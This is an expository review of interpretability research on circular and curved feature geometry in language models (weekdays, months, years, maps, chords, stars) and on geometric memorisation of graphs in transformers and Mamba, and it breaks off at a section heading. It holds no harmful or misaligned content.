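A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from single directions, but some concepts seem to need more than one. In several language models, the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles in calendar order. Years lie along a curve. A linear probe can read the locations of cities and landmarks accurately enough to draw a rough map of the world. A theory published in 2026 derives these shapes from how often words occur together, but it explains much less about how models calculate with them.

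### Features that need a plane

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that can't be broken down into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two groups in either of two ways. In the first, the groups are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this, because knowing how far north a place is hardly helps to predict how far east it is. A location is then two one-dimensional features. In the second, the inputs fall into two separate sets, and one group of coordinates is always zero on one of the sets. If each breed of dog has its own direction, for example, the "poodle" coordinate is zero for every other breed. All other features are irreducible.

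A circle is irreducible. The point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating a circle gives the same circle, so no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. A straight line passes through at most two of its points, which rules out the second condition. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each feature was to being reducible.

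Engels and colleagues found candidate multi-dimensional features by grouping the directions of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The sparsity penalty discourages two latents from being active at once, so an autoencoder should cover a circle with many latents that point in slightly different directions. These directions have high cosine similarities, so they end up in one group. In layer 7 of GPT-2, three groups placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. All three groups ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 on the combined score. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

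### Adding days and months

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as by guessing.

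They then edited the activation at the weekday's token in Llama and Mistral. A probe mapped this activation to a point on a circle of seven evenly spaced days. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. If later layers use the circle, the answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, edits like this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. At layer 5 of Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

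At layer 8 of Mistral, the circle found by the autoencoder worked nearly as well as the one found by the probe. Editing the autoencoder's circle put the new answer ahead of the old one by an average of 2.0 in log-odds, compared with 2.6 for the probe's circle. Editing layer 6 with the autoencoder's layer 8 circle still gave a lead of 2.3, but using the probe's layer 8 circle there had almost no effect. The probe may have fitted details specific to layer 8.

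### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the weekday circle represents time continuously, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to a time such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this at layer 30 of Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay nearer to Tuesday and "very early on Monday" nearer to Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. They also steered the weekday halfway along the ring towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering with a vector of the same length outside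 the ring's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to represent time of day along a separate direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

Uncertainty about the day also doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days. As the two days became equally likely, it moved inwards by 21 to 27% rather than sideways towards the other day.

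When Gupta and colleagues steered around the whole ring at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and then changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, but they steered at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. But part of the step-like pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names. Weekdays are also unusually discrete, so the same test on colours or years might give a different result.

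### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and works of entertainment. They ran each name or headline through Llama 2 models and recorded the activation at its last token. Linear probes then used these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and the date of everything else. The table gives the percentage of the variation that the probes explained on names and headlines not used to train them. The activations came from a layer about 60% of the way through the 70-billion-parameter model.

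| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Places in the United States | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Places in New York City | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Songs, films and books | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| News headlines | 74.6 | 73.9 |

The non-linear probes did hardly any better, so whatever the model encodes about place and date is almost entirely available to a linear one.

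A good map could still come from the probe instead of the model. If the model had only a separate direction for each country, a probe could assign "is in France" the latitude and longitude of central France, do the same for every other country, and produce a fairly accurate map that the model doesn't contain. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in its exact position. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

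Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. The evidence doesn't rule out a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates.

There is better evidence that a model uses its representation of position within a line of text. In a 2025 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which Karkada and colleagues cite, a language model represented this position along a rippled curve and used the curve to decide when to start a new line.

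### Position stored as size

A small recurrent network can store information without giving each feature its own direction or plane. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps updating a single list of numbers. Even the smallest network, with a list of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of the sequences exactly.

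A network can store several tokens along one direction. Suppose there are only two tokens, A = 1 and B = −1, and the network adds the first token in a sequence at full size, the second at half size and the third at a quarter. "ABA" becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.25, so the second is B. Adding back 0.5 leaves 0.25, so the third is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each token like a layer to reach the next.

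No linear probe can recover the second token in this example. Sequences with A in second place map to 1.75, 1.25, −0.25 and −0.75, and those with B map to 0.75, 0.25, −1.25 and −1.75. The two groups alternate in pairs along the line, so no single threshold separates them.

Csordás and colleagues tested the real networks by editing a token in the stored list and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. The edits in the first two rows of the table are based on the assumption that each position, or each pair of neighbouring positions, has its own subspace (a line, a plane or a larger flat space). The edit in the last row subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for that position.

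| Successful edits (%), by length of list | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Same vectors at different sizes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Only the onion edit worked on the two smallest networks. The largest ones used a separate subspace for each position, so networks may use the onion representation only when their capacity is limited.

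### What counts against the strong hypothesis

Lee and colleagues list both the circles and the onion as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but the two refute different versions of it. A circle contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction. It still lies in a plane, and two linear probes can read it, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this sense. Circles therefore fit the strong hypothesis if "direction" is widened to "subspace". The maps and timelines don't contradict the hypothesis even without that change, since a single direction is enough to read a latitude or a date.

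The onion is a more serious problem because all the positions share the same directions and differ only in size. The successful edit still added a vector, so the stored list looks like a sum of feature vectors, which Garg and colleagues call linear representation. But a dot product can't separate the layers, so the list fails their second condition, linear accessibility. The onion is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature can be read linearly, at least for very small networks on an artificial task.

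### Why the months form a circle

Suppose that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and February then co-occur as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the months' co-occurrence table is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a table is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

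For example, we can invent values that halve with each month of separation and add the values for both directions round the calendar. Months four apart in one direction are eight apart in the other, so their total is 1/16 + 1/256, or about 0.07.

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Number the months from 1 to 12 and give month m the entry cos(30°m), which completes one cycle per year. When we multiply the table by this vector, the months d places before and after m have the same weight, C(d), and their entries add up to

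cos(30°(m + d)) + cos(30°(m − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°m).

This is a fixed multiple of month m's own entry. The same is true for every d, so the table only stretches the vector, by a factor of

λ = C(0) + 2C(1) cos 30° + 2C(2) cos 60° + … + 2C(5) cos 150° + C(6) cos 180° = 1.95.

The sine has the same eigenvalue. The argument does not depend on the particular values of C, which affect only the size of λ. It also applies to waves with two or more cycles per year.

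If we turn the one-cycle cosine and sine into coordinates as in the earlier examples, month m lies at the angle 30°m on a circle of radius √(1.95/6) = 0.57. January is at (0.49, 0.29), February at (0.29, 0.49), and July, opposite January, at (−0.49, −0.29).

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

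Another wave alternates from month to month and has an eigenvalue of 0.33. There is also a constant, which is the same for every month and disappears when we subtract the average. The two-cycle wave repeats every six months, so it puts January and July at the same point. Adding one of its coordinates to the main circle bends the circle into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringle. The remaining waves add smaller ripples.

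Real months fit this theory well but not perfectly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane counted co-occurrences in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia for *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026). A single value for each interval explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months. In the resulting embeddings, successive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle and 66 degrees apart on the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60.

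### Reading a date from a curve

Years don't wrap round, so a range of years has two ends, and the year at each end has neighbours on only one side. The table is no longer circulant, but Karkada and colleagues solve this case for values that fall off exponentially with the gap between two years. If x runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and the value for a gap of Δx is exp(−|Δx|/σ), the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines of kx for certain frequencies k. These waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Each has an amplitude proportional to

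√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)),

so the faster waves are smaller. The first wave rises through most of the range. The second rises to a peak in the middle and falls again. Plotted together, they trace an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples.

It may seem odd that a linear probe can read a date from such a bent curve. But a probe adds up coordinates with weights of its own, and waves can add up to a straight line. Suppose the years run from 1700 to 2020, so that x = 0 is 1860, and that co-occurrence falls off very slowly. The sine waves are then close to sin(90°x), sin(270°x), sin(450°x) and so on, and a standard Fourier series gives

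x = 0.81 [sin(90°x) − sin(270°x)/9 + sin(450°x)/25 − …].

Using only the first one or two of these waves gives the following readings.

| True year | One wave | Two waves |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1860 | 1860 |
| 1940 | 1952 | 1942 |
| 2020 | 1990 | 2004 |

One wave is enough to put these years in the right order. Adding the second makes the dates more accurate, and the largest errors are at the end of the range. This could explain a result from Gurnee and Tegmark, who also trained probes on only the top principal components of the activations. The probes ranked places and events well with far fewer components than they needed to predict exact coordinates or dates.

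Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on probe error for evenly spaced sequences and grids that wrap round. The squared error of the best probe falls at least roughly as fast as 1/r for a sequence and 1/√r for a two-dimensional grid, where r is the number of components.

### Comparison with word embeddings and a language model

Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared them with the activations of Gemma 2 2B. In both, months formed a circle and years formed an open curve. The relative sizes of the waves in the word embeddings matched the theory's predictions, but the predicted overall size was usually wrong, which they attribute to negative eigenvalues in the real co-occurrence table. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

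Several deviations have plausible causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, perhaps because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. The word embedding for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded over the layers when the prompt was "The month of the year is May", but remained when the prompt was only the month's name. Gemma also gives similar activations to years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, because it splits years into separate digits.

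Karkada and colleagues also studied the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between them. Because the states don't form a regular grid, the researchers computed the eigenvectors numerically. The top eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma. The evidence is weaker than for months, because the researchers chose the parameters by eye and judged the match by comparing maps. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

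### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

The circle of months remains even without information about how often months occur with each other. The abstract of Karkada and colleagues' paper describes this experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually kept all the text and set the 144 cells of the co-occurrence matrix that pair months with months to the value for chance co-occurrence. This is a milder change, because deleting the sentences would also have changed how often the months occur with other words.

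They then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values. This requires compression, because an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the table exactly, including the erased cells, and the circle would be lost. An embedding with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the whole table, and these patterns fill in the missing cells.

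The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects how often each word appears. Word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words appear independently once the time of year is fixed, the co-occurrence of two words relative to chance depends only on the interval between their favourite times. The symmetry that the previous derivation assumed for months then follows for all seasonal words.

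Suppose g is a cosine wave with a height of 0.6. Averaged over the year, two words that peak an angle Δ apart co-occur 1 + 0.18 cos Δ times as often as expected by chance. If "ski" peaks in January, it occurs with "December" 1.16 times as often as chance and with "August" 0.84 times as often. With 1,200 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the excess over chance has a one-cycle eigenvalue of 0.09 × 1,200 = 108. Erasing the cells for the 12 months can change this eigenvalue by at most 0.09 × 12 = 1.08, or 1%. The eigenvectors barely change, so the months stay on their circle.

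The circle reappeared even when Karkada and colleagues used a table with only the months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-with-month cells erased. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, didn't restore the order. Karkada and colleagues also prove that the circle survives when words have yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, as well as a season. Networks that memorise graphs, covered in the next section, show the same reliance on top eigenvectors.

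### Chords and stars

Moving every month forward by the same amount is only one kind of symmetry. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to any group of transformations, such as swaps, reflections and rotations, that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. The embeddings are then made of the group's basic wave patterns, called its irreducible representations, and the text determines only how large each pattern is. For the months, these patterns are the sines and cosines above.

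They also tested the chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion swaps major chords with minor ones. If neither changes the co-occurrence table, the 12 major chords should lie on a circle, and the 12 minor chords on another of the same size, turned by a fixed angle. A table with both symmetries explained 82.2% of the variation in the real table, almost as much as one with only the transposition symmetry (83.0%), with 19 free values instead of 26.

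The embeddings formed the predicted circles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between predicted and actual positions. Chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart were neighbours, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, showed the same pattern with a similarity of 0.91. This is a weaker test because the predictions came from the model's own activations rather than from chord counts.

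The other new case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere with ripples. The sphere occupies three dimensions, and the ripples occupy further groups of five, seven and so on. Storan and colleagues found these groups in the activations of five of the seven models they examined. They also built embeddings from four old astronomy books totaling only 131,000 tokens. The cosine similarity between an object's position in the embedding and its true position averaged 0.55, with a median of 0.68. The median corresponds to an error of about 47 degrees. The map is rough, but they calculate that a text this short couldn't be expected to give a much better one.

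### How models calculate with these shapes

The theory predicts where word embeddings lie, and its proofs cover only those embeddings. The match with language models is an empirical finding, and Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how context moves "May" back onto the circle. The theory also does not predict whether the points between two words mean anything. Co-occurrence counts fix the positions of the seven weekdays, but seven separate points on a circle fit those counts as well as a continuous ring does.

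The edits by Engels and colleagues show that the circle supplies the day when a model works out that two days after Monday is Wednesday, but they don't show how the model does the addition. Later layers could rotate the day's position by two-sevenths of a turn. Small networks trained only on modular addition use circles in this way, according to earlier work that Engels and colleagues cite. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle to do the calculation. According to that paper's title, Llama uses base-10 addition for these problems. If so, it would treat Monday as a number, add two and convert the result back into a day.

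## Memorised graphs: the evidence for geometric memory

The embeddings of the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed the counts of how often months appear together, because many other words carry the same seasonal pattern. In an arbitrary list of facts, such as which randomly named places are neighbours, no fact can be inferred from the others. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on such lists in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They found that the embeddings came to reflect the layout of the whole map, including the distances between places that never appeared together, even though storing each pair separately seems the obvious solution. They tested four explanations for this and rejected all of them.

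### Two ways to store a list of links

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. For example, the path A–B–C–D has the edges A–B, B–C and C–D. A network that has memorised this graph takes one node as input and gives that node's neighbours the highest scores. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u, and f(u)[v] the score that the network gives node v when the input is u.

In associative memory, the embeddings carry no information about the graph, and a separate weight matrix W holds the edges:

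f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the edges. Suppose the four embeddings are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. W is then the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. A scores 1 with B and 0 with both C and D, so the scores don't show that C is closer to A than D is.

In geometric memory, the arrangement of the embeddings holds the edges, and the simplest version has no separate table:

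f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

We can use the path's Laplacian to find such an arrangement. This matrix has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 in the entries for each linked pair.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The eigenvector for 0 gives every node the same number, so it carries no information about the graph. The next eigenvector, called the Fiedler vector, is about (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65). Its entries put the four nodes in the right order, although the matrix records only which nodes are neighbours.

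This works because the Fiedler vector keeps neighbours as close together as possible, which is enough to put the whole path in order. Of all vectors with length 1 and an average of 0, it has the smallest total squared difference across the edges, 0.38² + 0.54² + 0.38² = 0.59.

If each node's embedding is its entry in this vector, A scores 0.18 with B, −0.18 with C and −0.43 with D. The score falls with each step away from A, even though A never appeared with C or D. The storage is only approximate, since B and C are neighbours, as A and B are, but score −0.07.

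### Finding a path from memory

To test whether networks store graphs this way, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph. Many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central root node, and each ends in a leaf. Given a leaf, the network must produce the path from the root to it. Only the first step is hard, because the paths don't branch after that.

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this task in 2024 to defeat networks that learn by predicting the next token. In their version, every prompt lists the edges of a new graph. During training, the network always receives the correct path so far, so it learns to find each later node by looking up which node follows the previous one. Because of this shortcut, it has to learn the first step without any help from the rest of the path, and it ends up guessing that step at random, even on very small graphs.

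Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had the network memorise one fixed graph. Some training examples paired a node with one of its neighbours, covering every edge in both directions. Others paired a leaf with its full path, covering 75% of the leaves. The test used the remaining leaves, whose paths had appeared in training only as separate edges.

A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch found up to 100% of the held-out paths on graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. The largest of these graphs had 10,000 paths of six nodes each, counting the shared root, so the chance of guessing the first step was 0.01%. The transformer also did far better than chance on a graph with 10,000 paths of ten nodes.

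The researchers then made the task harder by training the network only on the first step. Accuracy on that step still reached 100%, which is difficult to explain if the network uses a lookup table. Getting from the leaf back to the first node takes four lookups in a row on a six-node path and eight on a ten-node path, and training rewards only the correct first node, not the lookups that lead to it. A chain with one wrong lookup may score no better than a random guess, so the network would have to find the whole chain at once.

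When the researchers froze the transformer's embeddings at random values, it failed the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence that lookup tables are hard to chain. Nobody has proved this difficulty for facts stored in a network's weights, and most proofs about composition cover only the worst case in a class of problems.

A suitable geometry reduces the problem to a single step. If all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings, the network only has to pick the neighbour of the root that is most similar to the leaf. For example, if the leaf is (0.9, 0.1) and the first nodes of two paths are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 0.9 and 0.1, so the first path is correct. In the trained embeddings, leaves did tend to be more similar to the first node of their own path than to the first nodes of other paths.

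Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use the transformer's attention mechanism, also reached up to 100% and showed the same clustering. The transformer also did better than chance on a harder graph, in which every node along each path had two children, but it did much worse on that graph when the test paths lay in branches that had supplied no training paths.

Success on the large graphs depended on learning each edge in both directions. When trained only on edges leading away from the root, the transformer struggled to produce paths in either direction. This resembles the "reversal curse", in which a language model that has learned to recall B from A can't recall A from B. When trained only on edges leading back to the root, the transformer could often trace a path from leaf to root on the smaller graphs, but not from root to leaf.

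### Pressure from the reasoning task

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether the network arranges its embeddings by path because this helps it find paths. They trained networks on the edges alone, and the leaves' embeddings were still most similar to those of the first nodes on their own paths. When they then trained such a network on only the first step, it reached high accuracy on held-out paths.

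That was the peak accuracy, and it usually fell quickly with more training. The second stage also involved path-finding, which could itself have improved the geometry. The similarities from the first stage are cleaner evidence, although the pattern was much weaker in the transformer than in Mamba. A geometry also formed in networks trained only on the edges of four small graphs: a path-star, a 4×4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces. A reasoning task therefore doesn't seem to be necessary, though it may strengthen the geometry.

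### Limited capacity

A single layer of the main transformer should have enough room to store the graph with 50,000 nodes as a lookup table, so a lack of room probably doesn't explain the geometry. Nichani and colleagues had shown that a layer with about m² weights can store roughly m² associations between random embeddings of length m. The transformer's embeddings had 384 numbers, which gives room for roughly 147,000 associations, and the graph has about 100,000, counting both directions.

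A more direct test on the small graphs used a simple network with one weight matrix between its input and output embeddings. When the embeddings were frozen at random values, only the matrix could learn, so anything it stored had to be a lookup table. The network still learned all the edges. When the embeddings were also trained, a geometry formed, even though a lookup table would still have fitted the edges.

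A geometry formed in the 15-node ring's embeddings even when each had 512 numbers and the researchers used neither weight decay nor dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). To check that the embeddings themselves held the edges, they restricted the middle matrix to stretching or flipping the embeddings' main directions. They then measured the margin, the smallest gap between a neighbour's score and a non-neighbour's. If the margin is positive, the network can still distinguish every neighbour from every non-neighbour.

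The result depended on the training settings, however. The first column below gives the standard deviation of the random starting values.

| Starting embeddings | Learning rate | Weight decay | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | A geometry (margin 7.87) |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | A weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | A lookup table (margin −0.75) |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | A more geometric solution |
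| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 | A more geometric solution, with zigzags |

These experiments show that a geometry can form without limited capacity or weight decay, but also that a network can memorise the graph as a lookup table instead. Geometric memory therefore isn't a general property of networks that memorise. The geometric result is still relevant to practice, because the starting value of 0.02 is the usual one for GPT models.

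### Difficulty of finding a lookup table

Ease of training does not seem to explain why models learn a geometry instead of a lookup table, because the mathematics suggests that the lookup table is easier to find. If training simply increases the scores of linked pairs, the score Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v) of each edge rises fastest when W changes in the direction Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ. Adding up these directions over the edges gives exactly the lookup table. If the embeddings are nearly perpendicular, one step from W = 0 is enough.

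Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for language models. The simple network learned the lookup table in two steps on all the small graphs when its embeddings, of 512 numbers each, were frozen. With trainable embeddings, the geometry took about 100 steps to form on the small path-star, and about 200 steps in a wider comparison of graphs and learning rates.

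The gap is smaller under other conditions. The two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for the geometry to form. With 32-dimensional embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01, the frozen network needed about 500 steps to memorise the path-star or the grid. The experiment also compared two separate networks, one of which could learn only a lookup table, so it didn't measure how the two kinds of memory compete within one network.

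In earlier studies by Wang and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues, transformers learned individual facts long before they could combine two of them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network first stores the facts as a lookup table and later as a geometry. If so, it is unclear why training continues to change a network that already has the right answers.

### Economy of description

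Training may also gradually replace a long description of the data with a shorter one. In many tasks, a general rule is far shorter than a list of examples. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that a geometric representation doesn't save space on a path-star graph.

A lookup table stores the name of the node at the other end of each edge. With 50,000 nodes, each name takes about 15.6 bits, so 100,000 entries take about 1.6 million bits. A geometry stores a position for each node. Ignoring constant factors, the researchers' most compact arrangement uses about 13.3 dimensions to separate 10,000 paths, and about 2.6 bits in each dimension to place a node along its path. That is about 34 bits per node, or 1.7 million bits in total.

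If the graph's edges run in only one direction, the table needs half as many bits, but models still developed a geometry on small graphs. The minimum sum of squared weights grows with the number of edges for a table and with the number of nodes for a geometry. A path-star graph has almost as many edges as nodes.

This argument applies only to sparse graphs. If each of 1,000 nodes has 100 neighbours, there are 50,000 edges, and a geometry that fits the graph could be much shorter than a table. The comparison of weights also counts only the matrix that holds the table, not the embeddings the network needs to look up its entries. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that the geometry might be simpler by another measure, such as how little the loss changes when the weights move slightly.

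The researchers describe their arguments against the four explanations as empirical and informal, and say that a subtler pressure from the architecture or the data could still be responsible. Their arguments therefore apply only to simple versions of each explanation.

### Spectral bias in a two-layer network

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then asked where the geometry comes from when a network can't use an ordinary lookup table. They studied a simple version of Node2Vec, a method for embedding graphs. Each node has one embedding, used for both input and output, and the score of two nodes is the dot product of their embeddings. Training raises the softmax probabilities of each node's neighbours.

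If the rows of V are the embeddings, each training step changes V by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

T holds the target probabilities, which are split equally among each node's neighbours. P holds the model's current probabilities, and η is the learning rate. Training settles when CV is zero. C itself can't become zero, because no node in these graphs is its own neighbour, but the softmax always gives each node a positive probability for itself. So V must end up containing only directions that C maps to zero.

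At the start, large random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so each node mostly predicts itself and P is close to the identity matrix I. C is then close to T + Tᵀ − 2I, the negative of a normalised Laplacian. For the four-node path, this matrix has eigenvalues 0.08, −0.92, −3.08 and −4.08. The second eigenvector is about (0.57, 0.41, −0.41, −0.57). Its entries differ from those of the Fiedler vector above because T divides each node's links by its number of neighbours, but they put the nodes in the same order.

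Each step multiplies the component of V along an eigenvector of C by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If η is 0.1 and C stays fixed, ten steps leave 38% of the second component, 2.5% of the third and 0.5% of the fourth. In practice, C changes as the embeddings become less perpendicular. Its negative eigenvalues rise towards zero, and those closest to zero reach it first. The spectral bias in the Node2Vec model arises because their components then stop shrinking while the others continue to.

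The embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the graphs had nodes, but the model used only two dimensions for the ring and the grid. Earlier theories of graph and word embeddings, including those based on PMI, explained spectral bias by assuming embeddings with few dimensions, a penalty on large weights, early stopping or training on distant pairs, none of which was present in these experiments.

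The top eigenvectors contain global information because they also dominate the counts of longer routes. If each node in the four-node path is also linked to itself, the adjacency matrix has eigenvalues 2.62, 1.62, 0.38 and −0.62. Its cube counts the three-step routes between each pair of nodes, including routes that stay in place for a step. The cube has the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues are 17.9, 4.2, 0.06 and −0.24. The first two eigenvectors account for nearly all of the cube, and the second gives the order of the nodes along the path. A network that keeps only the top eigenvectors of the one-step table therefore keeps much the same information as a table of longer routes.

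The analysis is only a partial proof. It assumes that the softmax leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, which the researchers observed but couldn't explain, and that all nodes have about the same number of neighbours. In the four-node example, the constant eigenvector has a small positive eigenvalue (0.08), so it would grow, and the embeddings could all become the same if training continued for long enough. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that training may have to stop early to prevent this.

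### Zigzags

Some networks produced embeddings that looked disorderly, with neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This pattern comes from negative eigenvalues. For example, the adjacency matrix of a four-node path without self-links has eigenvalues 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62. The eigenvector for −1.62 is about (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), and its entries change sign from each node to the next.

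A zigzag helps the network avoid predicting the input node. If the scores use only the two positive eigenvalues, B scores 0.67 with itself and 0.50 with each of its neighbours, A and C. Including the most negative eigenvalue reduces B's score with itself to 0.09 and raises its scores with A and C to 0.86 and 1.09.

As in the king-and-queen example, a single set of embeddings can't produce a negative eigenvalue, so the simple Node2Vec model has no zigzags. A network with separate output embeddings or a matrix in the middle can have them. Linking every node to itself adds 1 to every eigenvalue, which moves the zigzag's eigenvalue from −1.62 to −0.62 and should weaken the zigzags. They largely disappeared when the researchers added self-links to the ring.

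Noroozizadeh and colleagues still count zigzags as geometric memory, because the embeddings contain the graph in factorised form. Their full definition is rather broad, since it also includes embeddings in any layer and arrangements from which a probe has to extract the distances. A good probe could supply some of the structure itself, as with the maps of cities in the previous section.

A picture of the embeddings can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose the four nodes have the embeddings (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Each node has a dot product of 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the remaining nodes, so the dot products contain only local information. A program that compresses the embeddings into a plot could still draw them as a line. The researchers therefore also compared the similarities of all pairs of nodes and measured how much of each eigenvector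 the embeddings contained.

### Why transformers are less geometric

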